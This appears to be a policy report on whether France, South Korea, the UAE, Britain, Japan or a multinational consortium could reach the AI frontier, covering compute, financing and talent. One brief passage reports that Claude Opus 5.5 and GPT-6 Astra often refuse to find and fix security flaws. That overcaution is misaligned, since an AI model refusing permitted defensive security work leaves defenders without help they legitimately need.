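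People arguing for national AI programmes sometimes claim that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. It is unclear who counted them, or how. Meeting either condition is enough, which makes a high number easy to reach. An Indian-born engineer at Google in California would count, and so would an American professor in London, although the same rule would also let both be counted for the United States.

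A different list of 100 people suggests a number lower than 87. Peng's *Meet some of the Chinese AI scientists* describes this ranking, which was made by the Shenzhen company Dongbi Data and the Chinese office of a United Nations agency. Half of the people on it work in China, and another ten are of Chinese origin and work in the United States. At most 40 people on this list could therefore meet the condition in the 87 claim, unless some of those working in China come from third countries.

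About 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, and CSET's study found that 87% of that group were still at an American institution in 2022. Third countries have produced many excellent researchers but have had trouble getting them back.

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which follows authors at a leading AI conference, found that 75% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States or China, up from 58% in 2019. The share with first degrees from other countries therefore fell from 42% to 25%.

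### Experience of training large models

Citations are becoming a worse guide to who can build a frontier model. According to Stanford HAI, companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, even though their share of notable models kept growing. The leading developers keep many of their methods secret, so some of the most capable people in the field publish little.

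Their skills are also hard to learn from papers. Some have to judge from small experiments which ideas will still work in a training run a thousand times larger. Others have to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks and quickly find out why a run has stopped improving. People mostly learn these skills by doing the work, so they need an employer that has the chips.

The number of people with this experience must be small. In May 2026, Epoch AI put revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. At those rates, their revenue in the first half of the year implies that each company had only a few thousand employees, including sales and office staff. If a third of them worked on building models, and the other leading American companies had similar teams, the United States would have about 5,000 such people, or one for every 44 people on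 Zeki's list.

The United Arab Emirates has about as many AI authors and inventors as Anthropic has employees, so a country doesn't need a huge research community to catch up. A few dozen experienced people could probably lead a team and train the rest. But people with that experience already have very well-paid jobs at companies with more chips than almost any government could offer them.

### Investment in the United States and China

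Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI. Investors also funded 1,953 new AI companies in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

The Chinese figure leaves out guidance funds and similar state funds. Governments in China set up guidance funds to invest public money and attract other investors. The Index says the figure "likely understates" Chinese spending, as The Next Web points out, but nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure by how much. State funds would have had to add $16 billion in 2025 to bring the ratio down to ten to one, which seems quite possible for a country of China's size. To match the United States, they would have had to add more than $270 billion, which seems unlikely.

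State funding can also come with state ownership. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Such a company can keep training models as long as its owners want, even if nobody pays to use them.

Figures for private investment also leave out what large companies spend from their own profits, which in the United States is the bigger sum. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the latest capital spending plans of four companies for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. The total is $720 billion to $740 billion, about two and a half times all private investment in American AI the year before, though some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The four companies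 spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Data-centre spending is therefore a better basis than private investment for comparing the two countries. The American lead in that spending was about ten to one in 2025.

### How today's customers pay for the next model

A developer can fund research with the revenue left after covering the cost of serving customers. Lenders and landlords also provide chips and buildings in advance when they expect the developer's future revenue to cover the payments.

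Anthropic's third-quarter results show how far this can go. Revenue was $17 billion and operating expenses were $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. Those expenses include the research for future models, so customers paid for about 97% of everything the company did. Without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations, which used no cash, Anthropic would have made a profit. (Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that came from an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

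The results also contain some warning signs. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on computing rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts.

Anthropic is replacing this expensive capacity with long-term commitments, which had reached $895.4 billion. Of that, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, revenue over the same period would be $68 billion, too little to cover those payments, let alone salaries. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or draw on its reserves, which stood at $146.6 billion including an unused credit line.

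Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Those two were earning at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI (2026). At 10% of that, the six Chinese companies together would earn about $10 billion a year, roughly what Anthropic alone spent on computing in the third quarter.

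According to Asia Society, people and businesses in China pay for video generation but spend very little on text and general assistants, so Chinese developers rely increasingly on customers abroad. If other governments restricted Chinese models, the developers would have less money to build the next ones. Alibaba and ByteDance could replace the lost revenue with money from their other businesses more easily than Moonshot or Z.ai could.

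### Can the spending last?

The hyperscalers are running out of spare cash. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year since early 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown by 23%. Epoch AI projected that the five companies' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeded its cash flow, while Microsoft's wouldn't until 2028 on current trends. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the twelve months to March 2026, down from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026).

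All five companies are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. But they must fund any further growth in spending beyond their cash flow with savings, new shares or debt. They are already borrowing heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and the Bank expects the industry to need even more money in 2027.

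The Bank of England is most worried about how the borrowing connects companies to one another. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank didn't predict a collapse, and it found that the British financial system had so far been resilient.

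Anthropic's financing is an example of these connections. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors committed $34.5 billion to a special-purpose company that buys Google-designed AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and then covers most of the remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt. Google gives similar support to lenders who put up $15.2 billion for the data centres. Both companies profit from the sale or use of the chips whose financing they guarantee.

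Epoch AI concluded in August that a lack of financing was unlikely to be what limits frontier computing in the near term. Investors had lent $4.5 billion of the chip money even without Broadcom's guarantee, though at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part. Higher interest rates alone would be bearable, because if the guaranteed part, $24 billion, had also carried 8.5% interest, the extra interest would have been $660 million a year, or about 1% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

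But these investors made their decisions during a boom, and the guarantees may not extend to much more financing. The first deal paid for a little over one gigawatt of computing systems. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, and if Broadcom guaranteed the same share of that, its guarantees would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Who would remain after a collapse?

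If lenders stopped financing data centres in 2028 and AI companies could no longer sell shares, existing chips would keep running, but the leaders' computing power would stop growing and some developers would fail.

Google would probably be the safest, since it has a profitable business, its own chips and a leading model. Its guarantees would cost it money, but they could leave it with data centres that Anthropic had planned to use. Anthropic's reserves are about twice what it owes in the next twelve months, so it could last a while, although banks might withdraw its credit line and customers might cut back. If Anthropic or OpenAI failed, another American company would probably buy its models and hire its staff. The United States would then have fewer frontier developers but would still be a frontier country.

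China might gain from such a collapse, because its developers are shorter of chips than of money and the state could keep funding them. If American computing power stayed level while China's doubled, China's lag would shrink by four to five months, by the earlier formula for converting a compute gap into a lag. That could bring China from seven months behind to within the three-month threshold. But Chinese companies would lose some foreign customers and have fewer new American models to learn from.

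A collapse would let other countries buy chips more cheaply and hire experienced engineers more easily. A government with large savings could do both, provided the US government allowed the chips to be exported. But many governments would struggle to find the money. The Bank of England notes that rising public debt has left governments less able to respond to shocks, and that fiscal and political uncertainty has pushed up borrowing costs, particularly in France. The Gulf states have large investment funds, but a crash would shrink those too. A buyer would also have to act quickly and keep spending, because the chips would need replacing within a few years.

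## Could a third country reach the frontier on its own?

No country outside the United States and China is likely to reach the frontier on its present plans. France is the closest. Its leading developer, Mistral, is probably eight to twelve months behind the best American models, which would make it near-frontier. Mistral mainly lacks money for computing.

The earlier cost estimates suggest that a developer needs roughly 43% to 64% of the leader's compute to stay within three months of the leader. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, so a country would need $17 billion to $26 billion a year for that share. A near-frontier developer needs 3% to 17%, or about $1 billion to $7 billion a year. Both costs will rise if the leaders keep spending more, though a project with few users could manage with less.

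### France and Mistral Large 4

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, released a preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and published the weights at the end of the month. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the model has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Mistral trained it from scratch instead of building on another developer's model. Training took about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in the company's own European data centres.

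Each of those chips counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. If they ran at 25% to 40% of their rated speed, the training took 1.3 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The top of that range is about as much as GPT-4 used, and even the bottom is more than the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. At $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, the run would have cost about $30 million, not counting experiments or later reinforcement learning.

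Mistral could afford a much bigger training run. It raised €3 billion in September from investors including Samsung, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). That money could pay for about a year of near-frontier computing, or less than three months at the frontier.

The preview of Mistral's Large 4 scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. This was the highest score of any model from outside the United States and China, but it was below those of open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis replaced several of the index's tests. The finished Large 4 scores only 26 on the new version (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*).

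Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions of the index, so its lead over Mistral grew from 20 points to 32, even though Mistral had improved its model in between. The new index is harder to prepare for because 60% of it uses private questions or answers, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro also lost ground, so the problem isn't specific to Mistral.

Large 4 doesn't appear to have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) yet, but comparing it with Chinese models gives a rough estimate of how far it trails American ones. Kimi K3 scored 44 on the older Intelligence Index, six points more than Large 4. The first American model to match K3 on the ECI came out seven months before Large 4's preview, which suggests a lag of at least seven months. If Large 4 is only as good as Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the lag was nearly eleven months. Both estimates assume that the two indexes would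 rank these models in the same order. The lag could exceed a year if Large 4's weaker result on the new tests is the better guide.

Mistral's earlier models show how quickly a country can fall behind:

- The November 2024 version of Mistral Large 2 scores 129 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which defines 130, was already five months old.
- Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scores 133 in Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*. OpenAI had passed that level almost eight months earlier.
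- On 1 September 2026, France's best model was Mistral Medium 3.5, with 142.5. On Epoch AI's list of record holders, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, which puts the lag at 17 to 20 months.

That last figure measures the lag on a given day, so it is somewhat longer than a lag measured at release. It is still well above the 6 to 12 months that *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) gave for European companies. That range fits Medium 3 and probably Large 4, but not the period between them. To stay near the frontier, Mistral would need another advance like Large 4 within months.

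There are signs that Mistral could build a frontier model. Mistral says three weeks of extra reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line, from 28% to 41%. In blind comparisons of coding answers, graders preferred Large 4 to Kimi K3 on 64% of prompts, but to Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%.

Mistral also says that Large 4 leads all open-weight models on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, with 19.7% against 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But that 0.4-point lead means little, because a version of the DeepSeek model scored 28%, about nine points higher, when Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark with its own agent software. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% with that software.

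### South Korea's contest

South Korea's government is running a contest to choose its national models. In August 2025 the science ministry picked five teams, led by LG, SK Telecom, the internet company Naver, the games company NC and the start-up Upstage. It planned to test their models about every six months and have two teams left by 2027. In January 2026 it dropped NC and Naver. Naver's model used trained components from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry wanted models that Koreans had built from scratch.

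The ministry's target is 95% of the performance of the world's best models. On the ECI, 95% of Claude Fable 5's score in September was about 154, a level American models had reached in December 2025. A Korean model that hit the target in September would still have been about nine months behind.

South Korea could afford more than the contest's budget of about 530 billion won ($390 million). SK Hynix, which belongs to the same group as SK Telecom, made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won ($33 billion) in 2025, more than a year of frontier computing would cost. However, its shareholders might prefer to invest that money in memory factories.

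In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, including up to 50,000 for the government. If they are all Blackwell chips, they equal about 650,000 H100s, more than a third of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But the chips will arrive over several years, and Samsung and Hyundai want many of theirs for factories and cars. South Korea's problem is that its chips, profits and researchers are spread across rival companies.

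### What American licences allow the Gulf states to do

The United Arab Emirates has enough money and is building power stations, but it needs American permission to import advanced chips. In May 2025 the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

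G42 is building the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites the project as an example of how even a rich middle power relies on American partners. As in Malaysia, the host can bargain for a share of the capacity but doesn't decide how the chips are used.

The chips that G42 buys for itself are more useful for a national project. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Each company's limit is equivalent to almost 90,000 H100s, which is nearly nine times what Mistral used to train Large 4 and about 5% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By the earlier formula, that could be enough to train a near-frontier model.

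The approvals came with security and reporting conditions and, more importantly, covered a fixed number of chips. A frontier developer needs a large new supply every year, so the US government could stop an Emirati rival just by refusing the next licence.

The UAE's record also shows that money isn't enough. In September 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, which used nearly a fifth as much training compute as GPT-4 and was the largest open model at the time. The institute's later models were much smaller. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, which was built on a Qwen model, but in December the university released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. None of these models scored above Mistral Medium 3.5 in Epoch AI's September data.

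### What would DeepMind's staff be worth to Britain?

Britain has many people who have built frontier models, while France, South Korea and the UAE mostly do not. But most of them work for Google DeepMind, whose American parent owns the models, the code and the chips. Chatham House describes DeepMind's sale, for around $500 million, as an example of Britain training talent and failing to keep it.

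If 300 of DeepMind's London researchers joined a British national project, they would form a team as large as Mistral's whole science team and save Britain the years it would take to train one. At $2 million each, they would cost $600 million a year, at most about 4% of the price of frontier computing.

Researchers hired from leading labs would also know which unpublished methods work. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, using current methods instead of year-old ones is equivalent to having six times as much compute. But that advantage fades at the same rate, and DeepMind has reportedly used non-compete agreements of up to a year, which would leave a researcher's knowledge up to a year out of date. Trade-secret law would also limit what they could use.

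People have already left in smaller numbers. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London in early 2026. Unlike DeepMind, it counts as a British developer under the jurisdiction rule.

Britain lacks computing power. Isambard-AI, its most powerful public AI computer when it opened in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. It could complete a training run the size of Large 4's in about four months if it did nothing else. The government's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, about as much as Anthropic spends on computing in six days.

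The UK government once considered building its own model and decided against it. *Against Comparative Advantage*, whose author worked on the Foundation Model Taskforce, recalls the conclusion that a "BritGPT" would be a poor use of taxpayers' money. That was probably right at the time, because any model the taskforce could have afforded would quickly have fallen behind.

### Japan

Japan has committed more public money than Britain but has fewer people with frontier experience. In December 2025 Japanese media reported that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on domestic AI models. That is around $1.3 billion a year, close to the minimum for a near-frontier developer. SoftBank, Sony and Honda support the National Foundation Model Initiative, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*.

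SoftBank has also invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, far more than the national programme's entire budget. The company could probably fund a Japanese frontier developer for a year or two, but it has evidently decided that an American one is a better investment. A government would have to persuade such companies that a national model is worth having even if it makes less money.

### The other candidates

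The dates in the table show when a model came out or when someone announced a figure, so some totals will have grown since then. "Computing power" covers only chips that the government or a domestic company controls or has permission to buy.

| Country | Home-built model | From scratch? | Computing power | Money | Developer's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Yes | At least 4,000 Blackwell chips (October 2026) | €3 billion raised (September 2026) | Private, with foreign investors |
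| South Korea | LG's K-EXAONE (January 2026) | Yes | Over 260,000 chips promised (October 2025) | 530 billion won for the contest (August 2025) | Domestic conglomerate |
| UAE | K2-V2 (December 2025) | Yes | 35,000 GB300 chips licensed to G42 (November 2025) | No separate budget published | State-funded university |
| United Kingdom | None near Mistral's level, leaving out Gemini | – | Isambard-AI, 5,400 chips (July 2025) | Up to £500 million (June 2025) | DeepMind belongs to Alphabet |
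| Japan | Several smaller models | Some | ABCI 3.0, about 6,100 H200 chips (January 2025) | About ¥1 trillion over five years (December 2025) | Mostly private |
| Canada | Cohere's Command A (March 2025) | Yes | No large public cluster | C$2 billion for computing (2024) | Private |
| India | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model (February 2026) | Yes | About 38,000 subsidised chips (late 2025) | $1.25 billion (2024) | Private |
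| Saudi Arabia | HUMAIN's Arabic models | Built on Llama 2 | 35,000 GB300 chips licensed (November 2025) | State investment fund | State |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha's models | Yes | JUPITER, about 24,000 chips (September 2025) | National initiative, size unclear | Cohere (2026) |
| Israel | AI21's Jamba series (since 2024) | Yes | No large public cluster | Mostly private | Private |
| Russia | Sber's GigaChat Ultra (November 2025) | Yes, according to Sber | Unknown | Unknown | State-controlled bank |

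Canada's Cohere is an established developer, but it focuses on business customers and has been spending far less than the leaders. It bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026, which left Germany without an independent developer of similar standing. Germany does have JUPITER, a supercomputer with about six times as many chips as Mistral used for Large 4, but scientists from many fields share it, and the European Union paid for half of it.

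India has a huge number of engineers and a large potential market, but its $1.25 billion AI budget is spread over five years and pays for more than models. Israel has one of the world's strongest groups of researchers for its size, though they often work for American companies. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, for example, has offices in Tel Aviv and California. Russia can't legally buy advanced American chips and has lost many researchers since 2022, so it probably has the worst prospects of the countries listed.

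The number of national programmes overstates how many countries are in the race. Stanford's AI Index found 44 countries with state-backed supercomputing clusters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). "Sovereign AI" projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of them. But *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses Epoch AI's database, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

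### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave these figures in Dublin on 13 November 2026 and said Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

€30 billion is about two months of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, and it would cover less than a year of Anthropic's computing bill. A single developer that received all of it could pay for one to two years of frontier computing.

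When the Commission first proposed gigafactories in 2025, it described sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Seven sites with Blackwell chips would have 1.75 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. But many companies and researchers will share the gigafactories, which will take years to build. If OpenAI's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, as the world's has, it will be 16 times as large by the end of 2028. Newer chips would also make the gigafactories more powerful, but not by nearly that much.

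A share of one gigafactory could still matter to Mistral, because a tenth of the planned capacity would be 175,000 H100-equivalents, about 17 times what the company used to train Large 4.

### Is a second-best model worth paying for?

Many advocates of national models don't expect them to reach the frontier. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a middle power should buy American frontier AI for as long as it can and keep its own model as a fallback in case it loses access.

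The argument for a state-backed laboratory starts with the risks of relying on foreign models. American companies already limit who can use their most capable models, partly for safety and partly to prevent distillation, and the US government can use access as a bargaining tool. The essay cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went to Japan to tell its government that selected banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. Developers may stop releasing open-weight models, and governments can't rely on Chinese models for national security work. A state-backed laboratory could improve on the best open models and give domestic companies a model to build on. It would also strengthen the country's position in negotiations with American suppliers, who would know it had an alternative.

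The essay's main example is POSCO, a South Korean steel company. In 1969 the World Bank advised against building a steel industry in a country with no iron ore and little domestic demand, but by 1981 it was calling POSCO the world's most efficient producer. The comparison is encouraging, but it leaves out that POSCO got its plans and technical training from Japanese steelmakers, including the company that became its main rival. No American AI developer is offering to train its competitors. POSCO also used a mature technology, so its first mill stayed useful for decades, whereas a language model is out of date within a year.

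Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that governments often overestimate the value of models behind the frontier. When two companies compete, or a hacker attacks a bank, even a small difference in capability may decide who wins. A country that builds its own second-best AI could therefore lose to one with the best.

Leicht also raises a political objection, which is that a government that has spent hundreds of millions on a national developer will be reluctant to admit that it is falling behind. The government may put off negotiating for American models, or push its own ministries and companies to use worse ones. Leicht gives the example of French civil servants who start every meeting struggling with a French-made video-call system before giving up and using the phone.

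Leicht sees three risks in relying on imports. A supplier might raise its prices, which a country can guard against by making it easy to switch. It might cut back supply when computing power is scarce, and contracts with several suppliers would help with that. Or it might cut the country off completely. A country needs a domestic or allied model only for this last risk, and Leicht accepts that Mistral could be a shared fallback for European countries.

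The two essays agree on more than their titles suggest, since both would put imports first and keep a fallback. They disagree about whether a national developer would help or hurt negotiations over imports, and neither has much evidence for its view. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also treats dependence on the two leading countries as unavoidable. It recommends ways of gaining more control, such as specialising in one part of the supply chain or using AI from several countries.

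A government willing to use Chinese models gains little from Mistral's Large 4 as a fallback, because it can already download a model at least as good for free. On the newest Intelligence Index, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score 32, compared with 26 for Large 4.

Large 4 is much more useful to a government that rules out Chinese models. In the Terminal-Bench comparison published by Mistral, it scores 41%, compared with 6% for Meta's Muse Spark Open and 3% for Reflection AI's Beam, both American open models. It is also good at finding and fixing security flaws, a task that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra often refuse. Maier points out that those refusals account for much of Large 4's lead on one security test, but that lead may still matter to a defender who needs the work done.

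Companies seem to take the risk of losing access seriously. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is marketing Large 4 to businesses that worry about it.

A United States willing to cut an ally off from its models could also stop selling it chips, a weakness of any fallback that neither essay discusses at length. The ally could keep running its existing model and train new ones on the chips it had, but it would fall further behind each year. That would still be much better than having no model of its own, and it might be enough to get through a dispute lasting months.

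### What could carry a country to the frontier

A country could reach the frontier on its own in three main ways. The simplest is to spend $17 billion to $26 billion a year, and more as the leaders grow. France spends a little under €60 billion a year on defence, so this would be equivalent to raising its defence budget by at least a quarter. The UAE's state funds could pay more easily, as could Norway's fund of about $2 trillion, but Norway has no developer to spend it on. The funding would also have to last through several changes of government, with no guarantee of a good model at the end.

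A third country could also reach the frontier if a leading company or its staff moved there. It could offer the company cheap power, fast permits and a friendlier government. But the company would need Washington's permission to keep buying American chips. The US government has already used export controls to restrict access to models, and it would surely consider using them to stop a company from taking its weights abroad. Investing in a company is easier but doesn't bring control. An Abu Dhabi fund owns minority stakes in several American developers, which gives the UAE a share of the profits but not ownership of the models.

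A third country is at least as likely to lose ground as to catch up. Mistral's €21 billion valuation is about a tenth of what Amazon plans to invest in 2026. If an American company bought Mistral, France would immediately lose its place in the ranking, much as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind. The French government would almost certainly block such a sale.

The third way is a cheaper method of building models. An ordinary efficiency gain would help the leaders too, so a small country would need to discover a method that reduces the advantage of having more chips, and then either keep it secret or be much better at using it. Leicht adds that searching for new methods itself takes a lot of computing power, and that the large developers have found several without losing their lead.

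Leicht calls it "exceedingly unlikely" that a middle power will build its own frontier AI, but neither he nor the forecasting groups give a probability. His argument is strongest for the next few years, because the data centres that will decide the race are already under construction, and weaker for 2035, because companies will have replaced nearly all of today's chips by then.

France is closest to the frontier today because a French developer has trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch and can pay for another. South Korea is probably next, with several capable teams, a central place in the chip supply chain and companies rich enough to fund a frontier developer if they worked together. The UAE could move faster than either, but only if the US government allowed it. Britain would need the biggest change of policy, but with enough money and chips it might progress fastest, because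 so many of the people it would need already live in London.

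## Could a group of countries build a frontier model together?

A group of rich democracies could afford to build a frontier model together, but by December 2026 no governments had committed anywhere near enough money. The most detailed estimate of the cost is about $500 billion over four years. The most likely members have announced about $20 billion of public AI spending, and much of that isn't for building models.

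Three proposals set very different goals. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes an all-out attempt to reach the frontier, though Leicht doubts that governments will try it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI but too few resources to compete alone. Its 29 co-authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and researchers from Oxford University and the Paris Peace Forum. *Three theses on AI value capture* (Garicano and Saa-Requejo) proposes a shared open-weight model deliberately kept behind the frontier.

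| | Leicht | Abecassis and colleagues | Garicano and Saa-Requejo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea invited | Bridge powers, no fixed list | Middle powers, no list |
| Budget | About $500 billion over four years | No total | None given |
| Compute | 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, 5–6 gigawatts | Members' supercomputers and the EU's gigafactories | A shared cluster, size not given |
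| Governance | A company owned mainly by governments | A few core sites under appointed leaders, overseen by members | A shared institution that keeps its weights open |
| Intended lag | None, about two years after launch | At or near the frontier | One or two "tiers" |

### Where the $500 billion comes from

Leicht proposes running the project like an American AI developer, with founders chosen for their research record. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Each government would appoint a senior "project czar" to deal with the company, so that officials stayed out of its technical work. Members would commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance and couldn't withdraw it if they left.

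He calls the total a rough approximation. Its parts add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Compensation for voters and industries | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting compute until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to American coding agents | 3 |

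The compensation would include electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres. The staff bill looks too high. It includes about $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but even at the top rate they would cost less than $5 billion over four years. Another $40 billion would pay 3,000 people an average of $3.3 million a year. But halving the staff bill would cut the total by only 6% or 7%.

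The number of chips matters more. Three million Blackwell chips equal about 7.5 million H100s. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, that would be 28% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2028. By the earlier formula, a frontier developer with few users needs roughly 21% to 32% of the leader's compute, so the project would have enough. If the chips arrived a year later, its share would be 11%, enough for a near-frontier model.

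Leicht also expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months that governments wait, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June 2026. A project launched at the end of 2026 would then cost about $600 billion, and one launched in mid-2028 about $900 billion.

### Why the blueprint looks cheaper

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. They expect the cost of a leading computing cluster to rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. A group of countries could afford either. Training is also well suited to cost-sharing. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter article on the blueprint, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training and each pay for their own use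 of the model.

But these prices cover only one run and one cluster, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, and a frontier developer pays for much more. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took about 10% to 12% of research computing budgets at OpenAI and Z.ai. If the blueprint's growth rate continues for another year, one leading run a year from 2026 to 2029 would cost about $26 billion in total. If those runs took the same share of the budget, research computing would cost roughly $215 billion to $260 billion. Leicht's estimate for chips, data centres and rented compute is $300 billion to $325 billion, so the two estimates are fairly close once they cover the same things.

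The blueprint's cost estimates for single training runs may be too high. Its estimate for 2026 is $1.1 billion, nearly five times the earlier estimate for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Analysts also disagree about whether good ideas can make up for having less money. Abecassis and colleagues favor pursuing new methods and making AI more reliable, citing DeepSeek and Mistral as developers that came close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht thinks a large developer with more chips and researchers would probably find any better method first.

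They also disagree about whether a project that missed the frontier would still be worthwhile. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it would bring researchers home and leave useful data and infrastructure behind. Leicht thinks it wouldn't be worth pursuing, because a second-best model wouldn't protect allies if the United States locked them out of the best models, and they could import better ones if it didn't. Leicht's argument goes too far, because a fallback model could still help in a short dispute.

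### A shared model that stays behind

Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most of the profit from AI will go to chip suppliers and organisations that use AI well, because customers can easily switch between models and cheap open models limit what leading developers can charge. They compare MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. A middle power therefore doesn't need the best model, but it needs the competition to continue. A shared open model would also be insurance against a supplier cutting off access or dominating the market.

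The paper calls the project "probably affordable" but gives no budget and doesn't define a tier. If a tier is a lag of about six months, the model would be near-frontier. The earlier estimates put the computing cost of a near-frontier model at $1 billion to $7 billion a year in 2026.

As with Mistral's Large 4, the case for a shared model depends on governments refusing to use free Chinese models, or on Chinese companies no longer releasing them. One of the people behind an earlier "CERN for AI" plan commented on the essay that independent tests showed Chinese open models falling further behind. That person no longer supports a publicly funded attempt to compete at the frontier either.

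### Could the members pay?

The table adds up the main public commitments of the six possible members. The EU counts as one.

| Member | Announced public money | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Up to €10 billion for gigafactories | 11.4 |
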